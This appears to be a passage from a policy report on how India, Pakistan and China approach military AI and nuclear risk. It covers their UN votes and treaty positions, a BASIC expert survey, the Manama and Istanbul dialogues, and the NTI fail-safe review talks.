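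Topychkanov still considers two-way dialogue more feasible, and would use wider talks for specific issues such as emerging technologies and autonomy. That is probably the most realistic arrangement, but it requires a regular nuclear dialogue between China and India, and the two governments don't have one.

### What China and Pakistan discuss without India

China and Pakistan find it much easier to meet. On 23 September 2025 the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS), a Pakistani think tank, held a one-day dialogue in Beijing with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. CISS (2025) lists sessions on global strategic stability, regional alliances, emerging technologies, and conflict prevention and crisis management.

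CISS calls this meeting track 2, but the participants' official ties made it closer to track 1.5. Three of the six Pakistani delegates had official roles. One advised the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, another advised the Strategic Plans Division, which manages them, and the third was the division's director for arms control. The Chinese side included a specialist from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, and scholars from military institutions.

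Participants like these could pass ideas to the relevant offices within days. Officials may not have needed those ideas, because Chinese and Pakistani diplomats had already discussed AI and emerging technologies at their official consultations in Beijing the previous month.

Talks between China and Pakistan can still help India indirectly. Chinese experts could learn how Pakistan would react if it thought Indian AI was tracking its mobile launchers, and in a crisis they might urge restraint on Pakistanis who have reason to listen. But neither delegation could explain India's intentions or correct a mistaken belief about them. The meeting was also partly about India, since the session on alliances covered the Quad. To officials in New Delhi who fear a war on two fronts, a meeting of Chinese and Pakistani nuclear specialists four months after the May 2025 conflict could look like coordination.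 CISS published the topics and many of the participants' names but no conclusions, which does little to reassure those officials.

The Chinese association also has Indian contacts. If it held a similar session on emerging technologies with an Indian institute, Chinese experts could hear both Indian and Pakistani views on the subject without a three-way meeting.

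## What India, Pakistan and China officially say about military AI

India, Pakistan and China say much more in public about military AI than about each other's nuclear forces. They say most of it at the United Nations, where governments have to vote and sometimes explain their votes. All three favour human control over the use of force, but they disagree about whether a treaty should require it, and they don't all mean the same thing by "human control".

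### Votes and endorsements

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on AI and weapons, none of them legally binding. One urged states to finish drafting the elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Another arranged informal exchanges on military AI in general, which governments and non-governmental organisations held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The third, a new resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), demanded human control and oversight of those systems as a whole, which cover much more than the decision to fire.

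| | India | Pakistan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 (164–6, 7 abstentions) | For | Almost certainly for | Abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 (167–5, 5 abstentions) | For, but abstained on two paragraphs | Almost certainly for | Almost certainly for |
| AI in NC3, December 2025 (118–9, 44 abstentions) | Abstained | Not against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, October 2026 (163–5, 9 abstentions) | Not against | Not against | Not against |
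| REAIM summit document, 2026 | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed |

The entries marked "almost certainly" are inferences. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every country that opposed or abstained on the first two resolutions, and Pakistan is not among them. For the NC3 resolution, it lists only the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Pakistan and China were therefore the only nuclear-armed states that did not vote against it. This is a modest sign that the three could agree on something, though not voting against a resolution commits a government to very little.

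India opposed the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but supported the one in 2025. Explaining the later vote, India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns". This shows that an Indian position on military technology can change within two years, though in this case India credited official redrafting and did not mention unofficial dialogue.

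The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands started in 2023, are a separate process that produces voluntary documents. The latest, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), lists 45 endorsing states, including Pakistan but not India, China or the United States. China endorsed the call to action from the first summit in The Hague, but not the document from the second summit in Seoul in 2024. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul document, and India has endorsed none of the three.

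India's absence is a little surprising, because the 2026 document is mild. According to REAIM (2026), military AI can reduce danger to personnel, improve the protection of civilians and support better-informed decisions, although it also carries risks. Indian diplomats make much the same argument. The text is voluntary, so fear of binding rules can't explain India's refusal to endorse it. India may object more to the forum, where mostly Western and allied states have taken the lead and India has no veto.

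### The talks in Geneva

India can block decisions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group under the treaty has been drafting elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", a phrase diplomats use because they haven't agreed whether the result should be legally binding.

By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and 130 had at some point supported a binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Pakistan spoke the third most often at the expert group's March session, after Russia and Austria, and India was also among the more active countries. Automated Decision Research doesn't list China among the countries that spoke five times or more, but its list has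 one country fewer than the total it gives.

In October, Peru's ambassador proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 negotiating days in each of the next two years. A week later, a General Assembly committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to five. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

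The treaty's review conference in November could not agree on Peru's plan. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened it overnight. They changed "protocol" to "instrument" and removed references to prohibitions and restrictions. At about 3:30 a.m., they changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" because Russia would not accept "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to write a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

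This outcome is close to what India wanted. A year earlier, India had praised the group for working by consensus on an instrument whose nature was left open, and the new mandate has both features. Pakistan wanted more, and its delegation said during the conference that the decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Neither Løvold nor JURIST names India or China among the states that blocked negotiations. Because Russia and the United States objected openly, a government with milder doubts could keep quiet and still avoid a treaty for now.

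### India's reasons

Indian diplomats want rules that balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", and they think the CCW is the right place to work them out. They have long regarded a binding treaty on autonomous weapons as premature. India's explanation of its vote on landmines, issued alongside the one on autonomous weapons, helps to show why. India supports eliminating anti-personnel mines eventually, but it says that states with long borders have legitimate defensive needs, and that other technologies must first be able to do the same job at a reasonable cost. By the same reasoning, India is unlikely to renounce autonomous weapons before it knows what they can do along its borders with Pakistan and China.

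India also rejects human rights law as a route to stricter rules. In its explanation of the vote on military AI, India (2025) said that international humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and that it does not accept human rights obligations there, including over the use of AI. Humanitarian law generally allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters, within limits that protect civilians. Human rights law is much stricter and usually allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

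India (2025) told the UN that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". But it abstained, arguing that AI could improve NC3, that governments lack a common understanding of the concepts involved, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. An Indian official could therefore accept AI that sorts early-warning data or checks communication links, provided a person gives the order to use nuclear weapons.

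India returned to the subject at the Conference on Disarmament in 2026. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that India's statement there and the NC3 resolution both express the conviction that human judgement must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. That is a fair reading on the decision itself, but it understates how the two documents differ on the use of AI before the decision.

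### Pakistan's reasons

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013, and it still wants binding rules. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, made this argument at the Security Council in September 2025. He warned that "AI must not become a tool of coercion", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025). Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI, warns of risks* (2025) reports that he also said AI without human control could destabilise the global order.

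The concern is partly about India. The Center for International Strategic Studies' *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies* reports on a conference in Islamabad where the chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs gave the keynote. Participants described India's adoption of military AI, with American help, as a serious challenge to Pakistan's strategic balance. They feared that AI-enabled surveillance and precision strikes would create "use it or lose it" pressure in a crisis. The speakers came from about a dozen countries, but none from India.

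So binding limits would suit Pakistan, since they would restrain a richer rival and have little effect on programmes that Pakistan can't yet afford. Indian diplomats know this and discount the Pakistani case. Self-interest doesn't make the case wrong, though, and Pakistan has also endorsed voluntary documents, which suggests it would settle for less than a treaty.

Participants at the same conference complained that export controls and unequal access could widen the technological gap between rich and developing countries. Pakistan would like its own access to advanced technology to grow and India's to shrink, and these aims are in some tension. It can defend both as fair, but a negotiator would have to choose which to press.

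### China's reasons

Chinese officials regularly say that humans must stay in control of military AI. In November 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrower than the NC3 resolution and close to what India told the UN a year later.

China's position on autonomous weapons is less clear. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to build. Under its definition, a weapon must operate without any human intervention, be impossible to switch off once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to evolve beyond what its makers expect. A drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off would not be banned. This definition lets China support a ban in principle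 while it keeps developing most autonomous weapons, and may also help explain its abstention in 2025.

China's other consistent theme is access to technology. In its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers to AI development. The main target is clearly American export controls on advanced chips. Chinese diplomats are therefore wary of any military AI rules that could give other governments a reason to withhold technology, even if they accept the principle of human control behind the rules.

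Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, has argued that China and the United States should write the rules for military AI as the dominant AI powers (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). India would not welcome that. Pakistan, which has argued for rules under the UN Charter, probably would not either.

### What the armed forces have built

India has described its programmes in more detail than Pakistan or China. Its defence ministry created a Defence AI Council and a project agency in 2019. In 2022 it unveiled 75 AI products for the armed forces, though this doesn't show that any unit uses them.

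India is also the only one of the three countries with public guidance for checking military AI before use. In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. Evaluators are to judge a system's reliability and robustness, its safety and security, and its transparency, fairness and privacy. These criteria could catch a target-recognition model that fails in fog or one that an enemy can easily fool. They cover a system's quality but not its strategic effects, so a very reliable system for tracking Pakistani missile launchers could pass every test and still make a crisis more dangerous.

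Pakistan's air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, but little is public about what the centre has put into service. Pakistan has published no guidance comparable to India's.

The Chinese armed forces aim for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports everything from sensing to command. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 they displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and four-legged robots, but spectators couldn't tell how much of this hardware can work without an operator. China has published diplomatic principles on military AI, but not its internal rules for testing and using it, if any exist.

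The clearest account of AI in the May 2025 conflict comes from the Indian Army. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran its information systems during the fighting, said in October 2025 that the army had used AI to combine data from many sensors and sources into a shared picture of the battlefield and to assess threats. This is decision support that is already in service. The army had an interest in appearing modern, but this is an ordinary use of AI for an army with a lot of sensor data. India also credited Akashteer, a network that automates air-defence reporting, with helping to stop Pakistani drones and missiles, though that kind of automation doesn't necessarily involve AI.

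Asif claimed at the Security Council that the conflict was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. He was probably referring to India's loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. One of them, the Israeli-made Harop, can home in on radar signals by itself, but it also has a mode in which an operator picks the target. Pakistan has not shown which mode India used, and homing in on radar signals is much older than modern AI. Public evidence supports the claim that India used AI to help with decisions during the conflict, and some weapons probably had some autonomy, but there is no good evidence that AI chose targets by itself. Neither government has said that AI played any part in handling nuclear forces.

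### Where the three positions overlap

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing in June 2026 that countries broadly agree that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that people must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. The last principle goes too far for India, which has said that AI might improve nuclear command. The table compares the three governments' positions on the points a common text would have to address.

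| Point | India | Pakistan | China | Could all three agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Stated at the UN | Implied by its general calls for human control | Agreed with the United States | Yes |
| Human control over all of NC3 | Wants more discussion; sees benefits in AI | Did not oppose it | Did not oppose it | Not yet |
| Humanitarian law applies to military AI | Yes, but human rights law does not | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the text leaves out human rights law |
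| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Premature | Wants one | Only for a very narrow class | No |
| Fair access to technology | Opposes stigmatising a technology | Opposes discriminatory restrictions | Opposes barriers | In general terms |

In a text limited to the points of agreement, each government would say that only people will decide to use nuclear weapons and that humanitarian law applies to its military AI, and perhaps add that such principles shouldn't hinder civilian technology. The nuclear promise would matter most, because India and Pakistan have never made it to each other. It would require no inspections and reveal nothing about either country's arsenal, but it would still allow AI to shape almost everything a leader sees before deciding.

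The three governments might find the sentence on technology harder to agree on than it looks. All three object to barriers, but Pakistan is alarmed by the technology India gets from the United States, and India could raise the same concern about what Pakistan gets from China. The wording would have to be vague enough to hide this disagreement, which is a fair reason to leave the sentence out.

The format of an agreement on military AI may cause more trouble than its content. On 2 November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee approved, by 180 votes to two, a draft by Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports that India cited cross-border security concerns in opposing it. India was almost alone in opposing a text that asked very little of it, so it would probably also refuse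 a regional declaration on military AI, especially one that Pakistan proposed. China would probably object too, because of India's nuclear status.

The three governments could get around both problems by making the same statement separately, perhaps at the Conference on Disarmament, where all three are members. India has already said what it would need to say. China would only have to repeat to everyone what it told the United States, without naming India. Pakistan would need to add a sentence applying its general principle to its own nuclear weapons, and it could do that without giving up first use or saying when it would use them.

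## How India-Pakistan dialogues have taken up military AI

Indians and Pakistanis discussed statements of this kind at an unofficial meeting in Istanbul in February 2025. Months later, India told the UN that humans would decide on any use of its nuclear weapons. BASIC, a British think tank, organized the Istanbul meeting and an earlier one in Manama to discuss new military technologies. The two meetings have produced the most detailed public record of India-Pakistan dialogue on military AI. The other main evidence comes from talks that American experts have held separately with Indians and Pakistanis about preventing the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

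Experts from both countries had discussed AI before, but in larger groups. In February 2019, SIPRI brought more than 30 specialists to Colombo, including Indians, Pakistanis and Chinese, to consider how machine learning might affect nuclear risk in South Asia (SIPRI 2019). It was the third workshop in a series that the Carnegie Corporation funded. The EastWest Institute's *Saalman and McConnell on Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk in Beijing* describes an earlier one, which had over 35 participants from seven countries. SIPRI used the workshops to inform its research, whereas BASIC sought measures that India and Pakistan could adopt.

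### The survey

BASIC began by asking experts which technologies worried them. In July and August 2024 it invited 109 people to complete an online survey, and 44 did: 13 Indians, 20 Pakistanis and 11 people from outside South Asia. Repussard and colleagues used a method called STREAM, which researchers first developed for assessing transport technologies. Respondents rated 11 military technologies, four of which were uses of AI:

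- AI for command and surveillance, which processes sensor data and helps commanders decide
- AI for information warfare, such as deepfakes and automated campaigns on social media
- AI for weapons, including targeting systems, drone swarms and missile defence
- AI for cyber operations, in both attack and defence

Some questions were about whether the technology might start a crisis, for example by provoking an attack. Others were about how the technology would affect the handling of a crisis, such as whether it would leave leaders less time to decide or weaken NC3. Ratings ran from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), so 4 was neutral.

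| Use of AI | Prevention: Indians | Prevention: Pakistanis | Prevention: others | Management: Indians | Management: Pakistanis | Management: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Weapons | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

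The neutral scores for command and surveillance are a little surprising, because some analysts worry most about decision-support systems. An average of 4 can mean that most people were neutral or that they disagreed strongly with each other, and Repussard and colleagues do not publish the spread. The wording may also have made respondents less worried, because the definition they read said that AI could bring "improved data processing, decision making, and operational effectiveness" to these systems.

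For crisis prevention, Indians and the outside experts gave AI for information warfare the lowest score of all 11 technologies, and Pakistanis rated only hypersonic cruise missiles lower. All three groups also thought it did more harm to crisis prevention than to crisis management. That makes sense, since a fake video can start a crisis when nobody is on alert.

Indians and Pakistanis gave AI very similar scores. The large gaps were mainly over weapons in which India leads, although Repussard and colleagues conclude that Pakistanis were much more negative about almost every technology. For crisis prevention, Pakistanis scored hypersonic cruise missiles 1.3 points lower than Indians did, and missile defence one point lower. The largest gap on any use of AI was half a point. For crisis management, Pakistanis were at least as positive as Indians about three of the four uses of AI.

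Respondents also rated how advanced each technology was in the two countries. Both groups put India ahead in most of them, but each thought the other country was ahead in AI for information warfare. Repussard and colleagues suggest this is because governments show off missiles for prestige but don't boast about disinformation. Another, simpler reason may be that people notice false stories aimed at their own country and see little of what their own side sends across the border. One participant in Istanbul thought this shared sense of exposure could be the basis for an agreement to limit the danger.

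Repussard and colleagues also report a "maturity-perception effect", in which respondents judged more developed technologies more harshly. Quantum technology for command and surveillance, which neither country is close to fielding, was the only technology that all three groups rated positively. If the effect is real, opinions of AI in command and surveillance will probably worsen as armies come to depend on it. But 11 technologies are too few to establish a pattern, and missiles with multiple warheads, which both countries have tested, don't fit it.

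The sample is also too small and hand-picked to support fine distinctions. BASIC already knew many of the people it invited, and Pakistanis were about twice as likely to reply as the others. If one of the 13 Indians had scored AI for information warfare three points lower, the Indian average would have dropped by more than 0.2, enough to erase the gap with the Pakistanis on prevention. People could skip technologies they didn't know, so some averages may come from fewer answers. The respondents came mostly from universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, so the survey is a reasonable guide to what a small community of specialists worried about in mid-2024 but a poor guide to what officials thought.

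### The meeting in Manama

In November 2024, BASIC brought Indians and Pakistanis together in Manama, Bahrain, to test the patterns in conversation. BASIC's *Addressing Emerging Nuclear Risks to Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* describes this meeting and the one in Istanbul as track 1.5 because current and former officials took part in a personal capacity. BASIC did not publish a list of participants, so it isn't clear how senior the officials were or whether both countries sent them.

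Participants picked five of the 11 technologies to discuss: AI for information warfare, AI for cyber operations, quantum technology, missile defence, and missiles with multiple warheads. They did not pick AI for command and surveillance, although it is the use of AI closest to a leader's decision.

On information warfare, participants feared that a deepfake could start a crisis or make one harder to end. They also thought AI could help, because software can look for signs of fabrication and flag false stories faster than human checkers. Such software would mostly help a government do its own checking. Officials in Islamabad would put little trust in an Indian finding that a video was fake if the video seemed to show an Indian attack.

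Participants worried that AI lets cyber attackers work faster, which leaves defenders less time to find out what is happening. They also saw a gap in the 1988 agreement that bans attacks on nuclear installations, because it does not explicitly cover cyber attacks on the systems that carry nuclear warnings and orders. AI could also help defenders by spotting intrusions as they happen and reducing false alarms that might otherwise lead to retaliation.

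Each side tended to describe its own systems as defensive and to assume that the other side knew this. For example, one participant said their country was developing quantum computing only to protect itself against cyber attacks, so the other had nothing to fear. A participant from the other side replied that the same technology would make a country much better at carrying them out. Mhairi McClafferty, who wrote BASIC's account of the meeting, similarly argues that an army may buy AI software to help its officers make better decisions, but the same software can make its strikes more accurate, and a neighbour can't tell which of these the army cares about.

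BASIC's view that this is mainly a problem of perception, which more dialogue might ease, is only partly convincing. As Repussard and colleagues acknowledge, an Indian leader who fully understood Pakistan's fears would still find it hard to reassure Pakistan without weakening India against China. In Istanbul, some participants thought the rivalry came largely from misplaced fear, while others saw a real clash of interests in which distrust and secrecy were sensible.

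The group in Manama was still confident in what one participant called the "culture of restraint" that had kept earlier crises under control. Six months later, India and Pakistan were fighting. The fighting stopped after four days, so the participants weren't necessarily wrong, but violence reached a higher level than in earlier crises before the two countries held back.

### What participants proposed in Istanbul

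The Istanbul meeting was about what India and Pakistan could do. Two Pakistanis, Rabia Akhtar and Adil Sultan, and two Indians, Ruhee Neog and Hina Pandey, wrote up the proposals. Sultan had been director for arms control at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, and Pandey had been a consultant to the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry. The four presented the proposals as personal views, not a consensus, and admitted that most would be difficult to carry out in present conditions.

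#### Declarations of human control

Participants reached a strong consensus that humans must never be out of the loop in nuclear command. They discussed whether India and Pakistan could each declare this publicly, much as Presidents Biden and Xi had done together in November 2024. Because each declaration would be unilateral, the governments would not have to meet or negotiate a text.

No outsider could verify such a declaration, because neither country would let inspectors near its nuclear command systems, and even an inspector who had seen the software could not know what a government might switch on during a war. The declaration would instead work by making a government embarrassed to break it and by guiding the government's own planners. Participants recognised that it would not remove the risks of relying on AI for advice.

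Some participants objected that declarations were not politically viable unless the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) acted first. They did not want India and Pakistan to limit technologies that were still emerging in South Asia while others developed them freely.

This is a serious objection to giving up targeting software or drones. It is much weaker against a promise that people will decide on nuclear use, which would require both countries to give up almost nothing, because neither is known to want a machine to make that decision. The proposal was probably too broad, as it covered "AI-enabled warfare" as well as NC3. An air-defence system facing a swarm of drones may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, so an army would give up some capability by making a promise about all AI-enabled warfare.

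Participants also looked for ways to involve the five. India and Pakistan might join the five's own talks on reducing nuclear risk, and all seven could then endorse human control together. Or the two could work through the Non-Aligned Movement, to which both belong, and ask every nuclear-armed state to promise never to delegate launch authority to AI. The Movement looks like the easier route, because China would probably object to joining India in a group of seven nuclear powers, while states could receive a demand from the Movement without recognising India's nuclear status.

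#### A ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command

Participants considered it urgent for India and Pakistan to extend the 1988 agreement by promising not to use cyber weapons against each other's NC3 or the satellites that support it. In McClafferty's account of Manama, each side would also have to tell the other about suspected cyber threats and consult immediately after an incident. The 1988 agreement is an attractive place to start because both governments regard it as a success.

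It may also be the wrong model, because it relies on the two governments exchanging lists of protected sites. An enemy could use a list of the networks and relay stations that carry nuclear orders to choose targets, so neither side would hand one over. Without a list, an intruder caught in a military network could claim not to have known that it carried nuclear traffic.

Verification would be harder still. The victim would have to work out who was responsible, and whether the intruder was spying or preparing sabotage. The four authors point out that critics already doubt whether each side declares all its military nuclear facilities, even though these are physical places. They also expect leaders to wonder whether the promise would hold in an intense crisis. Some participants thought a ban covering NC3 and satellites would be exceptionally difficult to achieve.

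A more modest suggestion was to protect data centres of national importance. This would do less for nuclear stability, but governments could list civilian data centres without revealing how they control their nuclear forces.

#### Using the military hotline

The hotline between the two directors-general of military operations (DGMOs) has the advantage of already existing. If a convincing video of a burning nuclear site circulated, or a radar network failed for no clear reason, either side could use the hotline to ask the other what had happened. Some participants preferred a new "cyber-nuclear" hotline for clarifying threats in real time, along with an official working group on AI and misinformation.

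Governments can set up a hotline without verification, but whoever answers has to decide whether to believe the caller. Repussard and colleagues recall two obstacles from BASIC's earlier work on crisis communications. One side may fear that the other will use the line to deceive it, and leaders may avoid calling in a crisis because they do not want to appear weak.

The DGMOs are also better suited to some questions than others. They talk to each other, as they did to end the fighting in May 2025, but their job is to run army operations. A general asked about AI in nuclear decision-making would have to find someone who knew the answer and was allowed to give it. The DGMOs could much more easily tell each other that a video was false or that a drone was not theirs.

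#### Autonomous weapons and non-state actors

Participants liked the idea of a regional ban on fully autonomous weapons, but they expected its scope to raise questions of sovereignty, because India, Pakistan and China all have territorial disputes. A ban would also have to define these weapons, which has been a problem in the UN talks. The authors thought a regional ban would become more necessary if those talks failed, and governments have since given the talks two more years.

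Another model was UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep materials for weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. Something similar might regulate the private companies that develop new technologies. Indians and Pakistanis disagreed on whether this was feasible, and some again wanted the five to lead. But they agreed that extending the resolution to emerging technologies would be useful against a third party that tried to draw the two countries into a war, for example with deepfakes. This framing may be promising because neither government has to accuse the other.

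#### A joint working group

The joint working group would require the least from the two governments. Technical experts and policy-makers from both countries would meet at the track 2 or 1.5 level to discuss only emerging technologies. They would compare definitions, examine how each side was introducing the technologies into its forces, and work on a regional strategy. The group would have no rules to enforce and so nothing to verify, but according to the proposal it would need political support and institutional backing.

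They suggest as a model the Standing Consultative Commission, which American and Soviet officials used to deal with questions about compliance with the SALT I arms control agreements. The comparison overstates the working group's standing, because the Commission was official and had signed agreements to apply.

But such a group would have useful work to do. Participants in Istanbul could not agree on whether "emerging technologies" meant new inventions or existing ones with new military uses. They also suggested that Pakistan's access to Chinese technology might be more limited than is often assumed. A group that met regularly could pursue questions like this, where each side may be planning for capabilities the other does not have. There is no public sign that anyone has set one up.

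### The talks on fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has been promoting fail-safe reviews, in which a government, acting alone, checks its safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. The United States has held two, in 1990–92 and 2022–24. In 2020 Sam Nunn, NTI's co-founder, proposed that every nuclear-armed state hold one. With NTI's support, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) then arranged separate workshops at which Americans met experts from China, India and Pakistan, according to APLN's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific* (2025).

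The Indian workshop took place in New Delhi on 4 February 2025, with current and former officials. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records agreement that AI, cyber and quantum threats to nuclear command deserved special attention. The group considered quantum computing a serious threat to secure communications, a much gloomier view than BASIC's survey respondents took. The Indians generally accepted that the reviews were valuable, but they argued that India's forces carried less day-to-day risk than American ones because NFU lets India keep warheads apart from missiles. This argument is sound for warheads stored that way, but it would not apply to any that India now sends to sea on a submarine.

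Former Pakistani officials and experts met the Americans online on 12 March 2025. They raised AI and cyber threats and were more sceptical of acting alone. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) reports that they thought fail-safe measures would be credible only if they were bilateral or multilateral. They also saw a tension between keeping a review secret, so that rivals could not exploit the weaknesses it found, and giving other countries the proof they would want that it took place. The Americans answered that each government could decide what to reveal, including whether it had held a review at all. This addresses the fear of exposure but not the Pakistani point about credibility.

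The second Pakistani workshop, held online on 20–21 May 2026, moved up to track 1.5. Participants worried that AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons would leave less time for decisions, and discussed how to ensure leaders could still check ambiguous information before considering nuclear use. They wanted reviews to cover technical faults, misinformation and the way people work with machines, because several small problems can combine in a crisis. For example, a false video might reach a headquarters just as a cyber attack was making its radar unreliable.

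The speed of AI development also changed participants' view of how reviews should work. The two American reviews were about 30 years apart, which is far too long for AI. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) describes a modular approach in which a government examines one technology or programme first and widens the review later. Participants suggested that even the American findings on AI, at most a few years old, might need updating.

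The move to track 1.5 is some evidence that Pakistani officials are interested. NTI calls it "remarkable" for a dialogue in only its second year, but NTI is an organiser and likely to praise its own meetings. Neither India nor Pakistan is publicly known to have held a fail-safe review or promised one. Either could hold one in secret, but then nobody outside government could credit the dialogue for it. The next full US-Pakistan meeting is planned for 2027.

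The fail-safe talks and the BASIC meetings involve some of the same people. Akhtar directs the research centre at the University of Lahore that co-hosted both Pakistani workshops, and Sultan co-founded Strategic Foresight for Asia, which joined as a co-host in 2026. This overlap helps ideas pass between dialogues, but it also makes discussion of AI in Pakistani track 2 depend heavily on a few people.

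Since Indians and Pakistanis meet only Americans in these talks, they can't question each other. The hope is that they will separately find the same weaknesses and then want to discuss them. In 2025 the American experts gave the example of cyber interference, which they said could lead to a global agreement against cyber attacks on nuclear systems. Participants in Istanbul had proposed something close to this. APLN's *A New Push for Nuclear Fail-Safe Measures* (2026) reports that the sponsors also asked the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to endorse fail-safe reviews jointly. Such an endorsement would meet the demand that the five go first, at least on this measure.

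### AI in the older dialogues

There is little public evidence that the longer-running India-Pakistan series discuss AI. The Jinnah Institute's notice of the October 2024 Chao Track meeting mentions "emerging security challenges", which may or may not have included AI. The notice of the June 2024 meeting mentions neither AI nor new technology.

The Ottawa Dialogue recommended official talks on new technologies and strategic stability as early as 2010, but USIP's *Ottawa Dialogue Recommends Nuclear Agreements for India and Pakistan* (2011) does not list AI among the dialogue's subjects. Pugwash has become more active on AI, though in global meetings. Its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes a consultation with 20 specialists in fields including computer science, physics and law. India-Pakistan meetings usually lack this mix of expertise.

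The Chao Track notices are only a few sentences long, so AI could have come up in Bangkok without appearing in them. If so, the organisers evidently did not consider it a main subject.

### Why AI could be put on the agenda

BASIC's grant guaranteed AI a place on the agenda, but Indians and Pakistanis still had to be willing to discuss it. Presenting AI as one of several emerging technologies, under the heading of crisis management, probably helped. Indians did not have to agree to discuss Kashmir in order to attend, and Pakistanis were not asked to give up first use of nuclear weapons. Both governments say they want to avoid an accidental war, so retired officers could discuss how to prevent one without conceding anything.

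The technology heading also allowed participants to discuss questions of nuclear doctrine that are hard to raise directly. In Manama, they talked about missile defence and multiple warheads, and in Istanbul about cyber attacks that could disable a country's ability to retaliate. There were still limits, as the Istanbul proposals include nothing on a mutual no-first-use pledge or India's threat of massive retaliation.

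AI has some advantages as a subject for dialogue. The two countries' positions on it are newer than their nuclear positions, so former officials have fewer fixed positions to defend. The survey suggests that the two sides also see the dangers in similar ways. Both groups gave information warfare a low score and each thought the other country was better at it, so neither could treat it as only the other side's problem.

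Discussing AI together with other technologies has left the dialogues less specific about it. Only two of the five technologies that participants chose in Manama were uses of AI, and the proposals from Istanbul are general. None specifies, for instance, which parts of an early-warning system should stay free of AI, or how an operator should check an alert. Participants generally agreed, but they may differ on how much the subject matters. According to BASIC, when the Istanbul group discussed Ukraine, Pakistanis stressed the role of new technologies in information warfare, cyber operations and faster decisions, while Indians gave these technologies less weight.

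### Whether governments have responded

Neither government is known to have adopted a measure because of these meetings.

| Istanbul proposal | What the governments have done since |
|---|---|
| Declarations of human control | India told the UN in 2025 that humans would decide on nuclear use; Pakistan has made general calls for human control |
| Ban on cyber attacks against NC3 | Nothing known |
| DGMO hotline for AI concerns, or a new hotline | Nothing known |
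| Regional ban on autonomous weapons | Pakistan wants a global treaty; India considers one premature |
| Joint working group | Nothing known |

India's statement is the closest match. It came after the Istanbul meeting, and participants had ways to pass the idea to officials. But the evidence of influence is weak, because the wording is too common to trace to Istanbul, the statement by Biden and Xi is an obvious alternative source, and no official is known to have credited the dialogue. India's statement does show that it was willing to say this without waiting for all five recognised nuclear-weapon states to do so together.

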